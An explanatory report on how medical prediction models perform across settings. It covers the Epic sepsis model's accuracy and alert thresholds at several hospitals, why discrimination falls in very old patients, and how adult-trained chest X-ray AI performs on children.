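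Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with the two from Michigan and got a pooled AUROC of 0.65. Its confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.70, is entirely below Epic's range. The average covers 922,754 encounters, but from only two health systems. The two Michigan studies cover overlapping dates at the same hospital, so the total probably counts many stays twice. The average is also a poor guide to any single hospital, because the researchers attributed 99.7% of the variation between sites to real differences rather than chance.

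### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the formula with many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before it. Epic also changed the outcome the model learns to predict to Sepsis-3, a research definition that requires a suspected infection (in practice, a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics) and measurably worse organ function. Hospitals can also tune the model by retraining it on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

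In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems, in the months after each system began using it. Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University each supplied data from one specialist hospital that takes complicated cases from elsewhere. Emory, in Atlanta, supplied data from six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth, in Cleveland, supplied data from a large hospital that serves many poor and uninsured patients.

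| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Median length of stay | 0.9 days | 1.25 days | 0.2 days | 0.2 days |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
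| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. The researchers ran version 1 in the background on the same patients, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 kept most of its accuracy when they counted only the scores from before a doctor had acted, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.90.

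Most of the alerts were still false. Oregon had the highest positive predictive value even though two other sites had better specificity, because sepsis was more common there. At MetroHealth, 96% specificity still left four false alerts for every true one. If staff responded to each high score as it appeared, they would have to deal with 21 to 35 high scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

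None of these figures is directly comparable with the 2021 Michigan result, because changing the definition of sepsis can change the AUROC substantially. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a tuned version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. It compared the same scores with three official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 with the definition that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, uses to judge hospitals. It was 0.89 with Sepsis-3 and 0.85 with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition. That range is almost as wide as the range across Wong's four sites, which all used Sepsis-3.

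### Copying another hospital's threshold

The alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases before they began ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, possibly far fewer, if it used Emory's threshold. With Michigan's threshold, Emory would catch more cases but raise more false alarms, and staff who see many false alarms tend to stop responding to alerts.

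*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic, the manufacturer, recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation. Even at that threshold, the alert would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at each of the other three sites.

The thresholds differ partly because the score is not a probability. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, and the same score need not mean the same risk at every hospital. Retraining adds to the differences, because each hospital that retrains the model gets its own version, which can score the same patient differently.

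Even within one health system, the best threshold depends on the patients. Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 9 best balanced sensitivity and specificity across all encounters at Mass General Brigham, where the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of encounters. For patients admitted from the emergency department to a ward, the best threshold was 18, which still flagged 36% of those patients and caught 69% of their sepsis cases.

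### Why accuracy differed between hospitals

Wong and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the sicker patients in specialist hospitals. This is plausible because most people in an emergency department don't have badly abnormal vital signs or blood tests, so a patient with sepsis stands out. In intensive care, nearly everyone has abnormal results, whether or not they have sepsis. Sepsis can also be harder to detect in patients with cancer. In Mohta (2026), *AACR 2026*, the physician Elizabeth Rubin explains that a suppressed immune system can blunt the usual response, so a patient with sepsis may have neither a fever nor a raised white cell count.

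The best evidence for this explanation comes from the Mass General Brigham health system, where the model, its tuning and the definition of sepsis were the same for everyone. Dutta and colleagues tested how well each score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours there. The AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, a study of a different sepsis model, found that 95.1% of the clinical variables examined had a statistically significant link with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Significance also depends on the number of patients, so some of that drop may only reflect a smaller intensive care group.

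Wong and colleagues also suspect that sepsis is harder to predict when it begins during a hospital stay than when the patient arrives with it. The two sites where most cases began in the emergency department did have the higher AUROCs. At Mass General Brigham, however, the model had a higher AUROC for patients admitted directly (0.80) than for those admitted through the emergency department (0.75), even though the direct admissions met the definition of sepsis later, a median of 35 hours after arrival compared with 2.9 hours.

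Another part of the difference comes from short visits by people at low risk. At Emory and MetroHealth, half of all encounters lasted about five hours or less. Such visits raise the AUROC because a patient with sepsis is easy to rank above somebody who soon goes home. In Dutta and colleagues' data from Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and 0.3% of those involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, the group ward staff would be watching.

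Short visits also raise the model's measured accuracy. Researchers usually represent each stay by its highest score, and a patient who leaves after five hours has had few chances to produce a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues measured this effect at three hospitals around Boston, where the median stay was 4.7 hours without sepsis and 6.8 days with it. The model's AUROC was 0.86 when they scored each stay once. The average AUROC fell to 0.62 when they made a prediction every hour, checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, and compared only patients who had been in hospital for the same time.

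Wong and colleagues' results suggest that short visits explain some but not all of the gap between their sites. When they evaluated each score separately, checking whether sepsis followed at any time in the stay, Emory's AUROC dropped from 0.90 to 0.76, below Oregon's 0.79. MetroHealth's 0.83 was still well above Michigan's 0.72.

Missing blood tests may matter too. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count, a routine test that includes the white cells. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. Hospitals differ in how quickly they can do this test, and these patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. They arrived already very ill, so leaving them out may have removed some of the easier cases and lowered Michigan's AUROC. The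 larger effect is on how much sepsis the alert can catch in practice. If it catches 60% of the remaining cases at each hospital, it catches about 42% of all sepsis at Michigan and about 54% at Emory.

There are only four sites, and they differ in all these ways at once, so nobody can say how much each cause contributed. The comparison within the Mass General Brigham system makes patient mix the best-supported cause, including both how ill the patients are and how many healthy people pass through the emergency department.

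### Accuracy by age, sex, race and ethnicity

Wong and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately by age, sex, race and ethnicity at each site. Sepsis was more common among older, male, White and non-Hispanic patients. The AUROC in each group closely followed the group's sepsis rate, and the researchers saw no major departure from this pattern to suggest that any of these traits had a separate effect.

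Accuracy still differed by age. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, 7.0% of stays by patients over 69 involved sepsis, compared with 0.7% for patients under 34. The AUROC was 0.75 in the older group and 0.87 in the younger. At a threshold of 25, the model wrongly flagged about a third of the older patients' stays without sepsis, so most of its alerts in that group were false. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the younger patients' stays without sepsis, but missed 65% of that group's 54 sepsis cases.

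A high sepsis rate is probably a sign that many people in the group are ill in other ways, and doesn't lower the AUROC by itself. The results by race fit this explanation. At Mass General Brigham, Black patients had less recorded sepsis than White patients (2.1% against 3.3%), and the AUROC was higher for them (0.92 against 0.88). Tuttle and colleagues found a similar difference in AUROC (0.89 against 0.84), though with only 77 sepsis cases among Black patients.

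The audit cannot show whether doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group than another, because Sepsis-3 counts only patients whom a doctor tested and treated for infection. Some comparisons also included few sepsis cases. Even MetroHealth, the largest site, had only 30 among Asian patients.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 on 145,885 encounters in Houston, where 59% of the patients were Hispanic and 26% Black. The alert caught 14.7% of the sepsis cases that began within six hours, and 7.6% of alerts were right. The six-hour limit explains much of this poor performance. Over the whole encounter, the alert caught 41% of cases, and 31% of alerts were right. The researchers thought that racial differences between these patients and those in Epic's data most likely contributed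 to the poor results, but they did not calculate accuracy by race.

### With and without local tuning

All four of Wong's sites had tuned version 2 on their own patients before using it, so the researchers say they cannot comment on the untuned model. The results also can't show how much of the improvement over version 1 came from the new design and how much from tuning.

Tuttle and colleagues have since tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays. Its AUROC of 0.86 per stay is within the range of the four tuned sites, and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, near the bottom of those sites' range. Their hour-by-hour figure of 0.62 is much lower than the 0.84 that Dutta and colleagues got for how well each score from a tuned model predicted sepsis within eight hours, but the two teams calculated it differently. Tuttle and colleagues' method removes the advantage a model gains when patients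 are compared at different points in their stays. None of these studies ran tuned and untuned versions on the same patients, which is needed to measure the benefit of tuning.

Tuning a sepsis model to a hospital should still help, because the model can learn how local doctors order tests and how ill local patients usually are. But tuning cannot make patients in intensive care easier to tell apart, as the Mass General Brigham results show, and the hospital still has to choose a threshold. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run any such model with its scores hidden from staff at first, and to check its accuracy before relying on it.

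Tuning also takes a lot of data. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters, and Mass General Brigham used about 250,000. The two smallest hospitals in that group, both of a type that serves rural areas, had 11,215 encounters between them in five and a half months. At that rate, each would need almost three years to reach Epic's minimum on its own.

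## Prediction in the oldest and most chronically ill patients

The sepsis model was worse at ranking patients by risk among those over 69 than among those under 34. Researchers have found similar drops in models that predict death, disability, fractures and heart disease, and the AUROC is often lowest among people over 80 and people with advanced chronic illness. Model errors can cause such a drop, but the AUROC can also be lower when every predicted risk is correct.

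### How far AUROC drops

Mak, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning prediction of survival in centenarians after age 100*, used public health records from Hong Kong. They first built models on 9,718 people who had reached 100. The best predictors of death were low albumin (a blood protein), frequent hospital stays and high urea, which can be a sign of failing kidneys or dehydration. They then tested logistic regression models on 174,606 people aged 85 to 105, using these three predictors plus age and sex.

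| Age | People | Died within a year | AUROC, death within one year | AUROC, death within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85–89 | 106,270 | 7.9% | 0.745 | 0.701 |
| 90–94 | 50,154 | 13.3% | 0.717 | 0.688 |
| 95–99 | 15,326 | 20.4% | 0.682 | 0.686 |
| 100–105 | 2,856 | 27.8% | 0.673 | 0.693 |

The one-year drop is too large to be chance. The AUROC of a simpler model, based on age, sex and a score for chronic illnesses, fell further, from 0.693 to 0.601. But over five years the main model's AUROC hardly changed, so very old age does not make every prediction harder.

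*Clinical risk prediction models for worsening heart failure events and all-cause mortality* (Patel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers 375,495 adults with mild to moderate kidney disease in one Californian health system. The researchers used more than 500 variables to predict death within a year, and tested their model on a fifth of the data, which they had held back. The AUROC was 0.902 for patients under 50 and 0.808 for those aged 80 or over. It was 0.913 at stage 1 of the disease, when the kidneys still filter normally but leak protein, and 0.785 at stage 3b, when they filter less than half as fast. Their model for worsening heart failure followed a similar pattern. The effects of age and kidney disease are hard to separate, because 42% of stage 3b patients were 80 or over, compared with 0.6% at stage 1.

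The patients in both studies came from the health system that supplied the development data, but Ngana, Wojtusiak and colleagues (2026) tested an existing model on a different population in *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool*. The tool predicts whether a person will need help with nine daily activities, such as bathing, eating and walking. Its developers used the records of 181,213 American veterans, 97% of them men, with an average age of about 72. The new patients were 843,836 nursing-home residents, most of them women, with an average age of about 80. One version of the tool uses an earlier assessment of what the resident could do. In predicting who would need help a year later, it had an AUROC of 0.808 for residents under 60 and 0.717 for those aged 80 or over. The version without an earlier assessment scored 0.622 and 0.581 for the same groups.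 The under-60s are an unusual comparison group because people of that age can qualify for Medicare through disability.

### Why AUROC falls when patients are alike

When patients in a group have similar risks, who falls ill or dies depends heavily on chance, so no model can rank them well.

Suppose half of a younger group have a 2% risk of dying within a year and the other half have an 18% risk. In an older group, half have a 25% risk and half a 35% risk. A model that predicts each person's risk exactly has an AUROC of 0.72 in the younger group and 0.56 in the older one.

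Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived a formula for this effect. The score here is the total that a logistic model adds up for a patient, which is the logarithm of the odds of the outcome. Assume that the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution both in patients with the outcome and in patients without it, and that the standard deviation is *s* in each. If the model is calibrated, the average scores of the two groups must then differ by *s*². Now draw one patient from each group. The difference between their scores has an average of *s*² and a standard deviation of *s*√2, so the chance that it is above zero is

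AUROC = Φ(*s*²/(*s*√2)) = Φ(*s*/√2)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. If *s* is 1.3, the AUROC is 0.82. If *s* is 0.9, it is 0.74, although the model is just as correct. The share of patients who have the outcome does not appear in the formula, so the higher death rate among centenarians would not lower the AUROC by itself.

Real scores are never exactly normally distributed, but the formula is a good approximation. Austin and Steyerberg tested it on 9,298 patients admitted to hospitals in Ontario with a heart attack. For a model that predicted death within 30 days from more than 30 inputs, the formula gave an AUROC of 0.855, and the actual figure was 0.853. It was less accurate for a model that used only age, giving 0.790 when the actual figure was 0.759.

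*Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* uses the formula in reverse to estimate the spread of risk from published AUROCs. Applied this way to the Hong Kong results for one-year death, the formula gives a spread of 0.93 at ages 85 to 89 and 0.63 at ages 100 to 105. If the model was right at both ages, the oldest people's predicted risks were about a third less spread out. The Hong Kong study reports only AUROC for these age bands, so its results don't show whether the model was right.

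Risks look more alike within an age group partly because age is such a strong predictor. *Effect of competing mortality risks on predictive performance of the QFracture* (Livingstone, Morales and colleagues, 2022) tested QFracture, a British calculator of fracture risk, on 5.4 million people aged 30 to 99. For hip fractures in women, the C-statistic, a version of AUROC for events over time, was 0.918 across all ages but 0.601 among those aged 85 to 99. In *Development and temporal validation of a calibrated machine learning model*, a model that predicts whether a blood culture will find bacteria shows the same effect more clearly. Its AUROC was 0.800 for children and adults together, but 0.676 when the researchers compared adults only with adults and children only with children.

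This matters less for the Hong Kong study, whose age bands were all about equally wide. Survival may explain more there, because people who reach 100 have often delayed or avoided cancer, heart disease and dementia, so those diagnoses distinguish among them less than among 70-year-olds. *Validation of the Finnish Diabetes Risk Score (FINDRISC) in a Central‐European Population* suggests something similar for diabetes. It reported an AUROC of 0.66, while most earlier studies, which included few or no people over 75, found 0.71 to 0.85.

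### Separating case mix from wrong coefficients

When AUROC drops, a hospital needs to know whether its patients are more alike or whether the model's coefficients, the weights it gives to each trait, are wrong for them. The model-based concordance statistic helps to answer this. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, describe how to calculate it:

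1. Use the model to calculate a risk for each new patient.
2. Ignore what really happened, and draw an imaginary outcome for each patient from that risk. A patient with a 30% risk "dies" in 30% of draws.
3. Calculate the AUROC of the model's risks against the imaginary outcomes, and repeat the draws at least 100 times to get a stable figure.

The model is correct about the imaginary outcomes by construction, so the result is the AUROC that a fully correct model would reach in these patients. Any difference between this figure and the AUROC in the development cohort comes from case mix, while a difference between this figure and the AUROC in the real outcomes suggests that the model's coefficients are wrong for these patients. Researchers can also refit the model to the new patients and see how much its performance improves.

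Nieboer and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients. In one simulation, the new patients varied less than the development cohort, but the model's coefficients were still correct. The AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, and the model-based AUROC was also 0.88, so the whole drop came from case mix. In another, the new patients varied more, but the link between trait and outcome was weaker. The AUROC stayed at 0.92 while the model-based AUROC was 0.96, so the wider case mix had hidden the effect of the model's errors.

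They then tested a model that predicts death after a brain injury on 14 other sets of patients. Its AUROC had been 0.71 in the patients used to develop it. In one of the new sets it scored 0.68. A correct model would have scored 0.69 on those patients, so case mix explained most of the drop. In another set it scored 0.64, when a correct model would have scored 0.70.

Neither the Hong Kong study nor the Californian one calculated this statistic, so they can't show how much of their drop came from case mix. The nursing-home study gives a partial substitute because Ngana and colleagues also rebuilt the tool on the residents' own data. For predictions a year ahead without an earlier assessment, the AUROC was 0.725 in the veterans and 0.592 in the residents, and rebuilding the tool raised the residents' AUROC to 0.682. Rebuilding therefore recovered about two-thirds of the drop, and that part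 probably came from patterns that held for veterans but not for residents. Narrower case mix may explain some of the rest, since the residents' scores on a 100-point scale of independence had a standard deviation of 24, compared with 30 for the veterans.

The rebuilt version that does use an earlier assessment had an AUROC of 0.96 at every time point from the present to a year ahead. Forecasts normally get less accurate further ahead, so this constant figure warrants caution. The study included only residents with at least three consecutive years of assessments, whose abilities may have changed little.

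The statistic shows whether a model is right given the facts it uses, but not whether other facts would separate the patients better. This limit matters for old patients. If two women of 90 have the same blood results and only one can still climb stairs, a model without information on mobility gives both the same risk. Its real and model-based AUROCs could agree perfectly even if adding mobility would improve its predictions.

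### Other causes of poor prediction in old age

Many models omit important differences between older people. Mak and colleagues had no records of their patients' thinking, mobility or grip strength. The review *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction in Older Adults* (Colantonio and Bittner, 2025) notes that heart-risk models recommended in guidelines often overlook frailty, depression and cognitive impairment. In the nursing-home study, the version with an earlier assessment did much better at every age, which suggests that such information is valuable. But adding it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. SENIOR, an American heart-risk model for people aged 75 and over described in the same review, includes mobility and a test of memory and thinking. Its C-statistic was 0.67 in internal validation and 0.59 in external validation, where it also substantially overestimated risk.

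Old people may also die of something else before the predicted event can happen. QFracture's developers used a standard method that treats people who die of other causes like people who move away, and assumes that both groups have the same future fracture risk as people still in the study. Livingstone and colleagues found that deaths from other causes were four times as common as major fractures from weak bones among women in their nineties, and almost ten times as common among men of that age. After allowing for those deaths, they found that QFracture greatly overestimated risk for many people aged 85 to 99. As the predicted risk rose, the share who had a fracture stayed flat or fell. Similarity between patients can't explain this mismatch, because a correct model would have given similar patients similar predictions.

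Accounting for deaths from other causes can correct predicted risks without much improving how well a model ranks patients by risk. In *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK*, Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues (2022) rebuilt QRISK3, the calculator of heart and stroke risk recommended in England, to treat death from other causes as a separate outcome. A second version, which added a score for chronic illnesses, was the best calibrated in older people and in people with several illnesses. But among women aged 75 to 84, its C-statistic, which measures ranking, was 0.616, against 0.613 for QRISK3.

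Some illnesses are also hard to tell apart. Patel, Sun and colleagues suggest that this is why their heart-failure predictions were weaker in patients with advanced kidney disease, since both conditions make the body retain fluid. Diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol raise the risk of heart disease by a smaller factor in older people than in younger ones, so a model that gives each of them the same weight at every age will exaggerate the differences in risk between older patients.

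Many models are built on studies that include few very old people. According to Colantonio and Bittner's review, most heart-risk models in current guidelines were built without them. More data from old people would help correct the coefficients, but probably wouldn't restore the AUROCs seen in middle age. The review lists ten heart-risk models built only on older adults, and just one had a C-statistic above 0.70. The Californian kidney study had 63,228 patients aged 80 or over, and AUROC still dropped in that group.

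### What a doctor can conclude

A lower AUROC in old age means the model is worse at identifying which of two old patients is at greater risk. It doesn't show that either patient's predicted risk is wrong. To judge that, the doctor needs a calibration plot for patients of that age, preferably one that accounts for deaths from other causes.

A flag can be correct more often in a group with a lower AUROC. Suppose the Hong Kong scores followed the normal pattern described above, and a hospital set a threshold in each age band to catch 60% of the people who would die within a year. About 17% of those flagged at 85 to 89 would die, compared with about 40% of those flagged at 100 to 105. But a doctor would learn less from a flag on a centenarian, because 28% of everyone that age would die within the year.

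When a model predicts similar risks for a group of patients, the predictions can still support a decision if they are accurate, such as raising end-of-life care with everyone in the group. If they are too high, doctors may give old patients drugs to prevent events that they are unlikely to live long enough to have. Age also pushes many healthy people over a treatment threshold. The American consensus *Managing Hypercholesterolemia in Adults Older Than 75 years* warns that a widely used set of heart-risk equations gives older people risks well above the usual level for discussing statins, even when their other risk factors are favourable. It still considers the estimates useful for explaining risk to patients and finding which factors contribute to it. Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues advise doctors to weigh life expectancy and other illnesses themselves, whichever calculator they use.

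How far ahead a model predicts also matters. The models that Mak and colleagues built for centenarians had AUROCs of only about 0.70, but the best of them were well calibrated for death within one or two years. A doctor could reasonably use those models' one- and two-year risks when planning care with a 100-year-old in Hong Kong. All the models were poorly calibrated for death within five years, so doctors should not use their five-year risks this way.

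## Adult-trained X-ray models used on children

A healthy baby's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's. Doctors judge heart size on an X-ray by the cardiothoracic ratio, the greatest width of the heart divided by the greatest width of the chest inside the ribs. According to *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine*, the normal range is 0.42 to 0.50, and a higher value may mean that the heart is enlarged (cardiomegaly). In newborns, however, a ratio of up to about 0.60 is normal, so a ratio of 0.55 could be a warning sign in a man of 50 but normal in a newborn. This is a concept shift, because the same image indicates a different risk depending on age, and a model that uses only the image isn't given the patient's age.

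Infants have smaller, more triangular lungs and a higher diaphragm than adults. They also have a large thymus, an immune gland behind the breastbone, which can look like disease on an X-ray.

### False alarms in healthy children

Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, measured how much these differences affect a model's errors. They trained a separate neural network to detect cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) on each of four public, mostly adult collections of chest X-rays, one from Vietnam, one from Spain and two from the United States. They set each network's threshold at the score that maximized sensitivity plus specificity on other X-rays from the same collection. They then ran the networks on X-rays of healthy adults and of healthy children aged up to 10 from a Vietnamese children's hospital. Nobody in either group had cardiomegaly,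 so every flag was a false positive.

The false positive rate had no consistent link with age among the adults, but among the children it rose as age fell, whichever collection the network had learned from. After the researchers rescaled the rates to make the four networks comparable, the correlation between the rate and age in years was −0.928, where −1 would be a perfectly straight downward line. The correlation measures how regular the pattern is, not how many children the networks flagged.

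Doctors use less radiation on children, which can reduce image contrast. The researchers therefore adjusted the images to remove contrast differences, but false positive rates in the youngest children stayed high. Differences between countries are also an unlikely cause, since the pattern appeared among children from a single hospital and in a network trained on Vietnamese adults. Heart size is the most plausible explanation. The experiment cannot show whether the networks also miss enlarged hearts in children, because none of the children tested had one.

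### The shortage of children's images

The networks had little chance to learn what a healthy infant looks like on an X-ray. Two of the four training collections included some children, but most of those children were older and almost none were infants.

Erdman and colleagues also reviewed 180 public datasets of medical images and found that only six consisted entirely of children. In the 117 datasets that gave enough information about age, 4,558 of 489,743 patients (0.9%) were under 18. Children accounted for about 4% of scans at seven American health systems in 2016, so the datasets under-represent them even relative to how often doctors scan them. Excluding cancer datasets, which contain mostly adults, raised the share only to 1.1%. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the review left out datasets that require the owner's permission, including most collections of childhood cancer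 scans.

The datasets held about 6 adult images for every child's image in ultrasound, 47 in X-ray, 295 in MRI and 302 in CT. The X-ray ratio overstates the supply of children's chest images, because 70% of the children's X-rays came from one bone-age dataset of hand images.

The shortage of children's data in public datasets affects new models because most researchers rely on those datasets. Of 46 papers on internal scans at a medical imaging conference in 2023 and 2024, 37 used public datasets and only one dealt directly with children. Developers also lose patients' ages when they combine old datasets into new ones. All eight of the reviewed datasets that reused data with ages left the ages out. The developers of MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in many kinds of scan, used 26 public datasets with an estimated 14 children among 8,508 patients.

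Only 17% of the AI devices authorised by the FDA, the US regulator, are labelled for use in children, and the label is weak evidence that a device was tested on them. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 149 devices with such a label. Developers had validated 28 of them on data that included children and 22 on adults alone. There was no information for the other 99.

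### Commercial adult software tested on children

Radiologists in South Korea and Germany have tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a product for adult chest X-rays, on children. It scores each X-ray from 0 to 100 for about ten kinds of abnormality and flags any score above 15, a threshold chosen for adults.

Shin, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, tested adult-approved software on 2,273 X-rays of patients aged 18 or under at a Korean hospital. The software had a sensitivity of 67.2% and a specificity of 91.1%, and it was right on 87.5% of the X-rays. Many of the false alarms involved the heart. The software found 18 of the 20 enlarged hearts, but only 12% of its flags for an enlarged heart were correct. It gave a three-month-old boy a score of 56 for cardiomegaly, although his cardiothoracic ratio of 0.50 was normal for his age. In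 a four-month-old girl, it marked a normal thymus as lung disease with a score of 88.

When the researchers ignored the findings about heart size, 238 X-rays still had a wrong result, and 81.5% of these came from children aged two or under. The software was wrong on about a quarter of all X-rays in that age group, compared with about 3% among older children. With the youngest children also excluded, accuracy was 96.9%, close to the 97% to 99% the manufacturer reports for adults. The 96.9% is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the age limit after seeing where the errors were, and the radiologist who set the reference standard had access to the software's results, which may have influenced their decisions.

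In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (2025), Agarwal, Rau and colleagues tested the software on 958 children aged 2 to 14 in Freiburg, Germany, and compared two age groups using the adult threshold.

| | Ages 2–6 | Ages 7–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 509 | 449 |
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Sensitivity | 88.1% | 86.2% |
| Specificity | 74.0% | 90.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 57.0% | 56.8% |

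The software missed about the same share of illness in both groups but raised far more false alarms in the younger one. The positive predictive values are nearly equal only because illness was more common among the younger children. The published figures imply that about 28% of them had a relevant abnormality, compared with about 13% of the older children. A hospital that checked only how often the flags were right would not have noticed the difference in false alarms. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the software mistook the thymus for an enlarged heart, and mistook lung blood vessels, which stand out in children lying on their backs, for fluid.

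The researchers then calculated that the best threshold for these children was 44.5. Compared with the adult threshold of 15, it would have cut false alarms from 134 to about 58 among the 758 children without a relevant abnormality, but increased missed cases from 25 to 40 among the 200 who had one. These figures are probably optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold and measured its performance on the same children.

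The Korean hospital got the opposite result. Shin, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing adult-oriented artificial intelligence for pediatric chest radiographs by adjusting operating points*, studied 7,357 X-rays and found that the best thresholds were at or below the adult one, ranging from 6 for fluid around the lungs to 15 for nodules. The results may conflict because the two teams set thresholds for different purposes. The Korean team set a separate threshold for each of four lung findings. The German team set one for the whole image, which counted as positive if any of seven findings did, including an enlarged heart. This gives an image more ways to trigger a false alarm, so it needs a higher threshold. The Korean patients also included newborns, while the German study left out children under two.

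In the Korean study, the software's overall AUROC for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, was 0.996, but at the adult threshold it caught only half of the cases in the youngest children, up to about two years old. Lowering the threshold to 11 increased this to only 60%, according to Laborie and colleagues, while a threshold of 3 caught every case among the patients used to choose it. The average patient with a pneumothorax was nearly 16, so these percentages probably come from very few small children.

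### Pneumonia models and larger networks

Some researchers think adult models are a good starting point for children. In *CNNs trained with adult data are useful in pediatrics*, Rollan-Martinez-Herrera, Díaz and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect pneumonia on adult X-rays. They discarded badly positioned images and those cluttered with tubes and cables, used trained readers to check the diagnoses, and trained the network on the chest area alone so that it would rely less on irrelevant parts of the picture. Its AUROC was 0.95 in adults and 0.82 in 5,856 X-rays of children aged one to five from Guangzhou, China. They argue that testing a model takes far fewer images than training one, so the few available children's images are better used to test adult models.

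An AUROC of 0.82 is well above chance, but Laborie and colleagues report that models trained on children have reached 0.91 to 0.99 on the same Guangzhou images. Rollan-Martinez-Herrera and colleagues point out that researchers have often trained and tested such models on the same image collection, so part of that advantage may be artificial.

In the newest comparison, *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) adapted eight networks to Vietnamese adults' X-rays and tested them on Vietnamese adults and children, using five labels that included pneumonia and tuberculosis. Six of the networks were foundation models, which developers first train on very large collections of images and then adapt to a particular task. Every network's AUROC was at least 0.10 lower in children. The most consistent model, RAD-DINO, already trained on large numbers of chest X-rays, scored 0.92 to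 0.93 in adults and 0.79 to 0.80 in children.

Accuracy in adults was a poor guide to accuracy in children. When the researchers adapted only the final layer of each network, two foundation models scored 0.85 and 0.83 in adults but 0.75 and 0.57 in children. A third model scored 0.81 in adults and 0.39 in children, which is worse than guessing. The adults and children came from different datasets, so differences in equipment or in how radiologists labelled the images may explain some of the drop. Some of the illnesses were also rare among the children, which makes the averages less certain.

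### Which tasks transfer, and from what age

Laborie and colleagues reviewed 20 studies in which researchers tested adult-trained models on children without changing them. The models did worse on children in all but two of the studies. The table gives examples, though some of the adult figures come from separate studies. The Dice score measures how well a model's outline of an organ or injury matches an expert's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

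| Task | Children's ages | Result in adults | Result in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining organs on CT | 0–2 | Dice 0.80–0.92 | Dice 0.07–0.65 |
| Outlining stroke damage on MRI | 1–4 | Dice 0.79 | Dice 0.57 |
| Detecting pneumonia on X-ray | 1–5 | AUROC 0.95 | AUROC 0.82 |
| Finding lung nodules on CT | 4–17 | Sensitivity 95.5% | Sensitivity 53.1% |
| Identifying cancerous thyroid nodules on ultrasound | 15.5 on average | AUROC 0.92–0.94 | AUROC 0.91–0.93 |

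Outlining the lungs on an X-ray is one of the tasks that transfer best from adults to children. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Deep Adult Lung Segmentation Models to the Pediatric Population*, compared a network trained on children with the same network trained on adults. For children under two, the child-trained network had a Dice score of 0.93, while the adult-trained versions scored 0.64 to 0.88. From two to ten, the version trained on three adult collections matched the child-trained one at 0.95, and from 11 to 17 it scored 0.98 against 0.97. The test groups contained only 11, 17 and 11 images, so the small differences in the older groups mean little. The variety of the adult data also mattered, as a version trained on a single Japanese collection scored 0.85 at ages two to ten, compared with 0.95 for the version trained on three.

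Models trained on adults to find lung nodules on CT miss many nodules even in teenagers, partly because children's nodules tend to be smaller. In one study they averaged 5.4 mm, compared with 11.0 mm in adults. One commercial program found 39% of the nodules in patients aged 12 to 18. When researchers counted only nodules of a size the program was designed to find, its sensitivity rose to 68%.

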